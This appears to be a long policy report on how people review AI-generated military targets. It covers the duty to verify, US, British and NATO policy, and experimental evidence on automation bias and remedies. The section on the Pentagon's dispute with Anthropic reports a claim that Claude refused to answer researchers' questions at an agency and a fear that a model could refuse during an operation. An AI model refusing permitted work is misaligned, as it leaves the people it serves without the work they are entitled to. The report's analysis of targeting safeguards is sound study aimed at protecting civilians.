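| Ukraine | Russian vehicles, people and buildings | Whether the object was real and still there | Brief descriptions, with no measured accuracy |

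Targets are easiest to verify in Ukraine, where a second look from a drone is often enough. They are hardest to verify with Lavender in Gaza, because a reviewer cannot see membership of an armed group in an image and has to find independent evidence of it. That takes time, and commanders reportedly removed the requirement to look for such evidence. A better model might have given them a shorter or more accurate list, but an officer with 20 seconds to review a target would still not have known who was holding the phone.

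## What do law and military policy require of the reviewer?

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender may be doing what his commanders allow, but whether the strike is lawful depends largely on rules that states agreed to in 1977. Those rules place duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Although the rules never mention human review of a machine's output, those people need some kind of review to fulfil their duties.

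### The duty to verify

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars between states. Under its principle of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The truck by the warehouse probably qualifies if it carries a launcher, but almost certainly does not if it carries drainpipe.

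Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.

The Protocol also requires forces, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, a school or another object normally used by civilians is not contributing to military action. This rule helps only when somebody has a doubt. A reviewer who sees only a yellow box has no reason to hesitate, even if "launcher" scored only slightly higher than "pipe" in the detector's output. At Minab, the staff were reportedly confident that the school was a naval facility, so the presumption could have protected it only if somebody had first done the checking that Article 57 requires.

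No treaty expresses the permitted doubt as a percentage. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. A 10 percent error rate like the one reported for Lavender indicates how much doubt an officer should have had about a name before checking it. It does not determine whether any particular strike was lawful, because each attack is judged separately.

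The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Britain, Ukraine and Russia. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three must still follow customary law, which consists of what states do because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats the duty to verify as customary in both international and civil wars. The US government criticised the study's methods, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions. Since July 2023 it has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A government defending a mistaken strike is therefore more likely to argue about what was feasible than to deny that it had a duty to verify.

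Whether the duty falls on a reviewer personally is less clear. Switzerland once held that parts of Article 57 bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, though it withdrew that reservation in 2005. An analyst who confirms a yellow box might neither plan the attack nor decide on it. But the commander can't examine everything alone, so the analyst's check is part of how the commander verifies the target. If the commander knows that the check takes 20 seconds and covers only the target's sex, the force would struggle to claim that it did everything feasible.

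### What is feasible when software saves time?

In law, "feasible" usually means what is practicable, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain adopted this wording for the Protocol, and it also appears in weapons treaties that the United States has joined.

In the earlier example, ten reviewers on duty had time to check the truck thoroughly at 1,000 nominations a day but not at 5,000. A commander who runs the system at the higher rate could say that nobody had time to open the intercept. That excuse is poor in the case of the warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow, because the commander created the shortage of time by choosing the pace. It is better in the case of the truck because, if the truck really carries a launcher, the crew may fire within minutes, and the commander may properly consider the lives that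 could be lost during a delay.

Extra checking may also take less time than it seems. Suppose a force has a list of 100 buildings and five of the records are wrong. Spending ten more minutes on each building would take reviewers about 17 hours. If that caught three of the five errors, a force with a week to prepare would struggle to justify skipping the extra checks.

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this duty in its review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It described the duty as high but not absolute. Commanders had to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. Because the duty depends on what means are available, new software can expand it. Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence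 behind a target, and a force that has this function would have to explain leaving it switched off.

The same committee reviewed the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, a case much like Minab, in which three people were killed. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but identified the wrong building, and military databases had not recorded the embassy's move to that site. The committee advised against holding the aircrew criminally responsible, since others had given them the wrong target. It also considered blame inappropriate for senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency.

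A state may therefore have failed in its duty to verify a target even though each person involved reasonably trusted the file and may not be personally guilty. UN investigators took a stricter view of the Minab strike and described the United States as reckless, but that was a finding about a state, and no court has ruled on it. A reviewer who had good reason to trust a file would probably have a strong defence, but it would be much weaker if the reviewer knew the file was years old and had time to open a current image.

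Legal scholars disagree about how much the law already demands of decision-support software. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued in a 2024 essay that the speed and scale of these systems can prevent the deliberation that precautions require, and that waiting often protects civilians better. Their argument is persuasive for planned targets. But when a launcher is about to fire, waiting can also harm people, so any duty to slow down would have to depend on the target.

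The ICRC accepts that good software can help people comply with the law by bringing together information they might otherwise miss, but maintains that people must make the legal judgements themselves, with enough time and understanding to question the output. The United States has argued in UN talks that existing law does not separately require human control, and that automation can improve compliance. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the legal duties on people and does not let them shift those duties to a weapon.

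The US and ICRC positions are closer on targeting intelligence than on autonomous weapons, because each leaves a person responsible for the attack. They differ on what that person may rely on. Under the US position, a commander could in principle use a machine's identification as verification if testing had shown it to be reliable enough in the conditions of the attack, whereas under the ICRC's, somebody would still have to be able to question the identification. Neither position would support relying on a detector whose error rate nobody had measured.

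Before a system reaches any reviewer, states have a further duty under Article 36 of the Protocol to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether a map that proposes targets counts as any of these. A state that decides it does not could adopt the map without this check.

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover targeting intelligence?

The best-known US policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

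The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only detects, fuses or summarises intelligence. That excludes most of the processing that took place before the commander saw the truck, including labelling it, tracking it and linking it to the radio call.

The boundary is harder to place once software connects to a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes one that finds, tracks and identifies potential targets or cues them to an operator, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets the weapon engages. This definition probably covers a gunsight that draws a box around a truck for the gunner. It arguably also covers the arrangement Palantir described to Janes, in which an operator approves a target and software completes the connection to the firing circuit. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly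 whether it classifies any part of Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon system.

Even if it did, the directive would give only limited protection against a wrong label. Fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous ones do not. US officials have also said that the "appropriate" level of judgement varies with the weapon and circumstances and need not mean manual control. A commander who carefully decides to destroy a launcher has exercised judgement over the use of force even if the label was wrong and there is no launcher.

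Other policies do cover intelligence software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with all AI. A White House framework from October 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based only on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise that basis. It also barred the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The NGA's "machine-generated" label would help to meet the first rule. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear whether the framework is still in force.

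### The 2026 strategy and Congress

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a different direction in an AI strategy he issued in January 2026. The strategy's projects include AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain". Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute, and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services.

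Under such language, the law and the Pentagon's own rules set the limits on a system's use. For targeting intelligence, the main limit is the duty to verify, because no US statute seems to require a person to check a machine's nomination for accuracy. Vetting and validation in US doctrine are policy, so officials could change or waive them more easily than a legal duty. There is no public record of the board waiving a targeting check.

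Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, the Pentagon must notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework could matter a great deal to reviewers if it required developers to report false alarms and misses, but Congress did not prescribe how much checking each target should get.

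The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not appear to have become law. It would probably not have changed the review of the truck, since a commander who approves the machine's nomination has authorised the strike.

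| US rule | Status | Does it reach software that only produces intelligence? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary duty to verify | Binding law | Yes, through the people who rely on the software | No single government |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | No | Pentagon leaders, who must notify Congress |
| 2026 AI strategy | Pentagon policy | Yes, but it aims mainly at faster adoption | The defense secretary |
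| Authorisation acts | Binding law | Partly, through the framework for assessing models | Congress |
| AI Guardrails Act | Proposal | Apparently not, if a person authorises the strike | Congress, which would first have to pass it |

### What a programme office has to write down

Policy affects what a reviewer sees on screen only if somebody turns it into a software requirement. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for where that should happen in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software.

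They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which fuses imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. They followed it through the planning phase, in which officials write the strategies for testing, security and support. At each step they asked whether the rules specified what the programme office had to produce or decide. For comparison, they put an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps.

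They graded guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none. Of the five subjects, only testing got "explicit". Human oversight got "partial", as did data governance, security and traceability, and the management of models after delivery.

The Pentagon has plenty of general guidance on oversight, but Lugo and Davis found that the pathway requires no oversight plan and sets no point for confirming that people can supervise or override the system. The flight-planning program had much less need of either, because its users could check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. A reviewer of the targeting system has to judge uncertain recommendations and recognise when the model is working outside the conditions it was built for.

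The "partial" grade for traceability may be just as important. The rules don't clearly require a record linking each release to the data, model and settings that produced it. If the detector started labelling drainpipe as launchers after an update, the office might not be able to tell whether the cause was bad training data, tampering or a fault in the code.

One analyst assigned the grades, and the programme was imaginary. The study covers only planning, so it does not show that any real system lacks an override or that reviewers miss more errors as a result. Its list of policies dates from November 2025, before Hegseth's strategy. The study does show that an office could follow the pathway and leave the details of human review to its own staff or a contractor. Some would no doubt do this well, but the pathway includes no standard way to tell which ones did.

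### The dispute with Anthropic

Contracts can also limit how a military uses software, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who should set those limits. Anthropic's language model, Claude, ran inside Maven. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after the system had processed damage reports.

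Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later talks, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

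That February, Pentagon officials publicly denied wanting either use and objected to a company deciding which lawful operations could go ahead. Anthropic's chief executive replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

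In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation, and the judge's permanent injunction still blocks it. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The statute behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system.

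On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures, but considered the error harmless. It concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term, whereas the California judge saw punishment for the company's public statements.

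The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

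Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November. No result appears to be public, and the second designation remains in force.

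Neither court decided how carefully people must review machine-generated targets, and Anthropic's two limits did not address that question. Claude could have ranked the truck as a priority without breaching those limits, as long as a person approved the strike. Replacing Claude with another company's model does not change the reviewer's legal duties.

The appeals ruling may still discourage suppliers from asking for restrictions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same power against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A company that wanted a contract to require an independent check of every nomination, for example, would have to consider that risk. Supporters of the Pentagon's position could fairly answer that such a requirement belongs in law or military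 policy, where it would apply to every supplier, but neither currently contains it.

### Britain and NATO

British policy covers more of the software that reviewers use, because the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, including systems that are not weapons. It builds on principles from 2022 that require the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and require the ministry to define how people control a system throughout its life.

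For someone reviewing the truck, the requirement to understand the output is more useful than a promise of human judgement over force, because it gives the analyst grounds to object to a label that comes without a score or a source. But like the American wording, the directive leaves open how much is "appropriate", and it sets no minimum time or evidence for approving a target. It is also internal policy, so a breach would not by itself make a strike unlawful. Britain does, however, have a treaty duty to verify targets as a party to Additional Protocol I.

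NATO adopted principles for responsible AI in 2021. They apply to AI in general and include clear human responsibility, traceability and explainability. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, so its staff now face many of the same questions as American reviewers.

The principles are political commitments and do not give the allies identical legal duties. Nearly all members are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. If a British and an American officer were reviewing the same truck, the British officer would have a treaty duty to verify it, while the American would have a customary duty. In most cases they would have to make similar checks, but if they disagreed, the British officer might have to refuse a strike that the American considered lawful.

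### The talks in Geneva

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

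About 100 countries wanted binding rules on "killer robots" soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The conference agreed to two more years of work and left open whether the result would be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

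A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee, but that vote could not bind the states that opposed negotiations in Geneva.

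The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Such a treaty would matter greatly for weapons that choose their own targets, but it might do little for the reviewer of a Maven nomination. The experts' earlier drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without a person intervening in those tasks. Under a definition like that, one click of approval could be enough to put a system outside the treaty. The experts could prevent this by specifying what a person has to know or do for an intervention to count, but the new mandate doesn't require them to.

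A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 addresses the reviewer more directly. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree that people who use such systems or approve their use should be trained in the systems' limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and has no procedure for checking whether anyone received the training.

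## What would make review more reliable?

Besides training reviewers to notice errors such as a drainpipe labelled as a launcher, a force can change what the screen shows, the order in which people work, and how many nominations each person handles. Most of the measured evidence on these changes comes from medicine or online experiments with members of the public, so it is a better guide to whether a change helps than to how much it would help in a targeting cell.

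### Showing the source and age of each record

The easiest remedy for an old record is to show when someone last established the fact. Next to "weapons store", the map could display "one informant, March 2016, not checked since". It could also group copies, so that three database entries derived from the same informant appear as one report. The date would supplement the NGA's machine-generated label, which identifies the steps software performed.

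In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who saw only its answer got 21.8 percent of the questions right. Adding links to sources raised this to 31.8 percent, but participants still got more than two-thirds of these questions wrong.

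Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link, compared with one minute when they didn't. When the chatbot was wrong, they also did better if they had opened a link (37.0 against 24.2 percent). But those who opened links may have been more careful people to begin with.

An extra minute on each of 1,000 daily nominations would take about 17 of the 240 hours that ten round-the-clock posts supply each day. But *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI less were more likely to consult the underlying evidence. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct nominations is therefore probably the least likely to open the source. That is a reason to put the date on the map itself rather than behind a link. Software could block approval until the reviewer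 has opened the source, but it can't make anyone read it.

### Requiring a fresh image or an independent source

A reviewer can see from a record's date that it may be wrong, but needs new evidence to know what is there now. A force could require an image from the past week for a building, or from the past few minutes for a truck, and have an analyst write down what it shows. At ten minutes each, 1,000 buildings would take 167 hours of analyst time, which ten posts staffed around the clock could supply in less than a day. Sensor time to collect the images is probably harder to find than analyst time.

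For a person suspected of belonging to an armed group, the equivalent rule is a second, independent source. "Independent" needs a strict definition, because people find agreement persuasive even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 laypeople judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

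The agreement was therefore uninformative, but it still affected participants' decisions. When the display showed that the two conclusions agreed, participants rejected wrong advice 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent when they saw only the combined verdict. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight such cars. The same model had produced both conclusions, much as one system might process both an image and an intercept.

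A workable rule would count a second source only if different people or sensors collected it and the first source did not influence how it was selected or interpreted. An intercept would fail that test if it was linked to the truck because the truck was already labeled "launcher."

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Automation bias has less effect on someone who has already made a judgement. The reviewer could see the truck without its label, write down what it appears to be, and only then learn what the machine concluded. This might add half a minute for a truck, and more for a case that depends on several records.

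Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared two ways of working. In one, a person received the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if the two disagreed. Separate judgements were 4.45 percentage points more accurate, but between a fifth and a half of cases needed the second person.

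The whole average gain came from the 77 percent of cases in which the AI was right, which is a problem for targeting. When the AI was wrong, separate judgements with a tiebreaker were about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI.

A force should not copy the tiebreaker, because it would let more wrong nominations through. Suppose, as before, that each reviewer independently rejects half of the wrong nominations and 5 percent of the correct ones. If one objection is enough to stop a nomination, 50 percent of the wrong ones get through. If a second reviewer can overrule the first, another 25 percent get through, for a total of 75 percent. The force would lose far fewer real targets (0.25 percent instead of 5), but it would make 50 percent more wrong strikes. When reviewers disagree about the truck, the force should take another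 look at it instead of holding a vote.

The first half of the method has better support. When people had judged correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. But when they were wrong, they accepted a correct contradiction only 34 percent of the time. The medical evidence on whether to judge before seeing the AI's answer is thin and points the other way. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found one that tested the order, in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

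Reviewers may defer to a mistaken AI even after making a correct judgement themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which trainee doctors chose the wrong treatment plan to match a mistaken AI estimate in 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly. A reviewer might similarly write "pipe" for an object the software labelled a launcher, then approve the nomination anyway. The software could prevent this by holding any nomination whose label doesn't match what the reviewer wrote.

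### Confidence scores that hold up locally

On a road where launchers are rare, a detection scored 0.9 can have only a 1 percent chance of being a launcher. To correct this, engineers would check a sample of recent detections from the same region and restate the score as a frequency, such as "about 1 in 100 detections like this one is a launcher". Reviewers could then spend their time on the doubtful cases. Most of the effort goes into establishing what each sampled detection actually was, and even with 100 checked detections at a given score, the estimated frequency can be off by up to 10 percentage points.

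Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI expressed high certainty. People may also fail to use accurate information about an AI's reliability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, well short of what they could have expected from copying those answers.

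A good score also applies only to the task the model performed. A detector can correctly assign high confidence that an object is a building while the database is wrong about what the building is used for.

### Explanations

The artillery targeter who clicked "accept" had little indication of why the machine had flagged anything. Explanations might make such reviews more reliable, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. Jackson and colleagues, who left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, found that of 13 studies that measured performance, five showed an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

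Higher trust is not a benefit in itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants became more confident after seeing explanations, but their accuracy barely changed (49.8 percent before, 48.8 percent after). In the chatbot experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 percent when the chatbot was right, but lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 percent when the chatbot was wrong.

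This pattern can make explanations look better than they are. If an AI is right nine times in ten, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. A targeting reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes, so average accuracy is the wrong measure.

The content of the explanation matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. For the truck, such an explanation might outline a cylinder visible through a gap in the tarpaulin and give its length. The reviewer could check those details, unlike a phrase such as "consistent with known launchers". The explanation would take only seconds to read, but engineers would have to confirm that the outlined pixels influenced the result.

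### Someone who looks for reasons to reject

By the time a nomination reaches the reviewer, most of the work on it has gone into finding reasons to strike. A separate person or tool could look for reasons not to, such as a newer report on the warehouse or an intercept that places the radio inside a building. The function Palantir added after Minab is one version of this check.

Checking the flagged records could take only a modest amount of staff time. In the earlier example, a tool flags 80 percent of the 20 outdated records among 1,000. If it also flags 5 percent of the 980 sound ones, it flags 65 records in total, 16 of them correctly. Checking all 65 at 15 minutes each would take about 16 hours.

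A warning also has to change what the reviewer decides. In the used-car experiment, showing participants that the photographs and the specifications pointed to different conclusions made no difference. They rejected wrong advice 46.7 percent of the time with the display and 46.2 percent without it. Nobody had told them what a disagreement meant. Ziadeh and Knoche describe mixed results for showing people evidence against a recommendation. In some studies users took longer over the recommendation, and in others the evidence only added to their mental workload. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that participants got 30.3 percent of the questions right when the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer happened to contradict itself, compared with 16.7 percent when it was consistent.

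So the objection should be specific and should stop the nomination until somebody answers it in writing. Human objectors also need the power to stop a nomination. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created an office to argue against prevailing assessments, but the Hamas attack of 2023 still surprised the agency.

Checking one narrow question at a time may help too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is about court cases that a claimant can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant assessed each legal requirement separately and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the study counted over-reliance only where reviewers without the assistant got the answer right, so it is weaker evidence about mistakes that almost anyone would miss. For the truck, reviewers might ask "Did the video ever lose sight of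 it?" and "Who last confirmed what this warehouse stores?"

### Limits on nominations per reviewer

A reviewer with 36 seconds can't do any of these checks. A full check of the truck takes about 13.5 minutes by the earlier estimate, so a reviewer could do about 30 in an eight-hour shift with breaks. Thirty reviewers could then handle 900 nominations a day. To review 5,000 a day, a force would need about 167 reviewers on shift each day, or a system that nominates fewer targets. Nominations above the limit would have to wait or expire, because letting them through automatically would be worse than having no limit.

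Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time pressure worsened clinicians' diagnoses when they worked alone. Hurried clinicians who had AI did as well as unhurried colleagues because they relied on it. This reliance helps when the AI is right, but a reviewer who relies on the machine to save time is not checking its output.

Volume also affects how people feel about the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded participants' opinions, not how many errors they caught, and checking only borderline cases would miss errors the AI made with high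 confidence.

### Training

Teaching reviewers about AI in general may do little to make review more reliable. According to Jackson and colleagues, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and clinicians who knew more about AI performed the same or worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), AI suggestions misled people with experience of AI 32.3 percent of the time and people without it 40.2 percent. But the experienced group also changed their answers less often when the AI was right and they were wrong, so part of their advantage was a general reluctance to change their answers.

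Skill in the task itself looks more useful. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6 percent and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 percent. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

The most promising exercise is probably for reviewers to practise on the system's real past mistakes and learn straight away which ones they missed. None of the 45 medical studies gave users feedback on their performance. If 30 reviewers each practised for one day a month, it would take about 5 percent of their working time.

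### Logs

A log of each review may help prevent later wrong strikes, although it cannot stop the current one. It should record the time spent, the sources opened, the image the reviewer saw, the version of the model that produced the label, and the reviewer's stated reason for the decision. With such a log, the US military could have established whether AI played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

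*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between overseers who correct single outputs in real time and those who watch for patterns over days or weeks. Logs mainly help the second group. If reviewers rejected three times as many launchers after a software update, someone reading the logs could trace the change to the update within days. The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no measured effects. Storage is cheap, so the cost is mostly the salaries of the people who read the logs. Commanders would also have to be careful about what they reward, because praising long viewing times would teach reviewers to leave windows open.

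### Planting errors in the queue

A force can find out whether any of this works by giving reviewers cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and tells the screener the result. Screeners also see weapons more often this way, which should reduce their tendency to miss things that seldom appear.

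*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the test images of threats inserted into baggage X-rays. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. But 51 screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners recognise some images as fakes, the 88 percent overstates how well they would find a real weapon.

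To test reviewers, targeting staff would plant wrong nominations, such as a school with an old military label or a track that jumps from one truck to another at a junction. No one must be able to strike a planted target. The software could show reviewers a copy of each nomination with no connection to the target list, the strike planner or any weapon, and release the nomination only after confirming that it is real. A planted dynamic target could still divert a drone or distract someone from a real attack. Tests with dynamic targets therefore belong in a replayed shift on a separate system, although reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder.

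If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 90 percent. With ten planted errors a day, a cell would get this result in five days and use about 11 hours of reviewers' time. The method is poor at ranking individuals. A reviewer who catches four of five errors also scores 80 percent, but the interval runs from 28 to 99 percent.

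### Auditing what reviewers approved

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that testers thought of. To find other kinds, auditors can draw approved targets at random and investigate each one thoroughly, using evidence the reviewer didn't have.

Suppose auditors examine 300 approvals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, but it is probably below about 1 percent. If it were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct approvals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which three divided by the size of an error-free sample gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95 percent confidence. At four hours per case, the audit would take one person 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks.

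An audit is only as reliable as the auditors' ability to establish the truth. If they would recognise only half of the errors, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper limit of 2 percent on the error rate, rather than 1 percent. If they can't resolve 30 of the 300 cases, up to 10 percent of the sample could be wrong. Auditors who look up each building in the database that the reviewer used will learn almost nothing. Audits should take place before a strike where possible, because a bomb may destroy the evidence and an early audit can still save lives.

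The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can be compared with the error rate found by auditing approved targets. Suppose a separate audit of nominations, before anyone reviews them, finds that 5 percent are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors, about 1 percent of approved targets should be wrong. If the audit of approved targets finds that 4 percent are wrong, the planted errors were probably much easier to spot than the real ones.

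### An old entry, a swapped track and a misjudged person

Three errors could arise earlier in the process. A database lists a school as a naval facility. A tracker has switched from a launcher to a similar flatbed truck carrying pipe. A classifier has marked a man as a militant because he is carrying his brother's phone.

| Remedy | School listed as a naval facility | Track on the wrong truck | Man with his brother's phone |
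|---|---|---|---|
| Source and age of records | Shows that the entry is old | Little help, since every detection is recent | May show that two reports share one origin |
| Fresh image or independent source | Very likely to reveal the school | An image helps only if the load or the truck looks different | An image shows a man; a source who knows him could help |
| Judging first | Works if the image is recent | Weak if both loads are under tarpaulins | Weak, because there is little to judge by eye |
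| Calibrated score | No help | Useful if the tracker reports near ties | Shows how often such matches are wrong |
| Explanation citing evidence | May just repeat the old entry | Could point to the moment of the switch | Could list the calls, but not who made them |
| Separate search for objections | Could find the 2019 remarks | Could replay every crossing | Could ask who has the phone today |

Better training and limits on workload make reviewers more likely to carry out all of these checks, but they provide no evidence about the school, the truck or the man. Logs and audits would help mainly with later cases.

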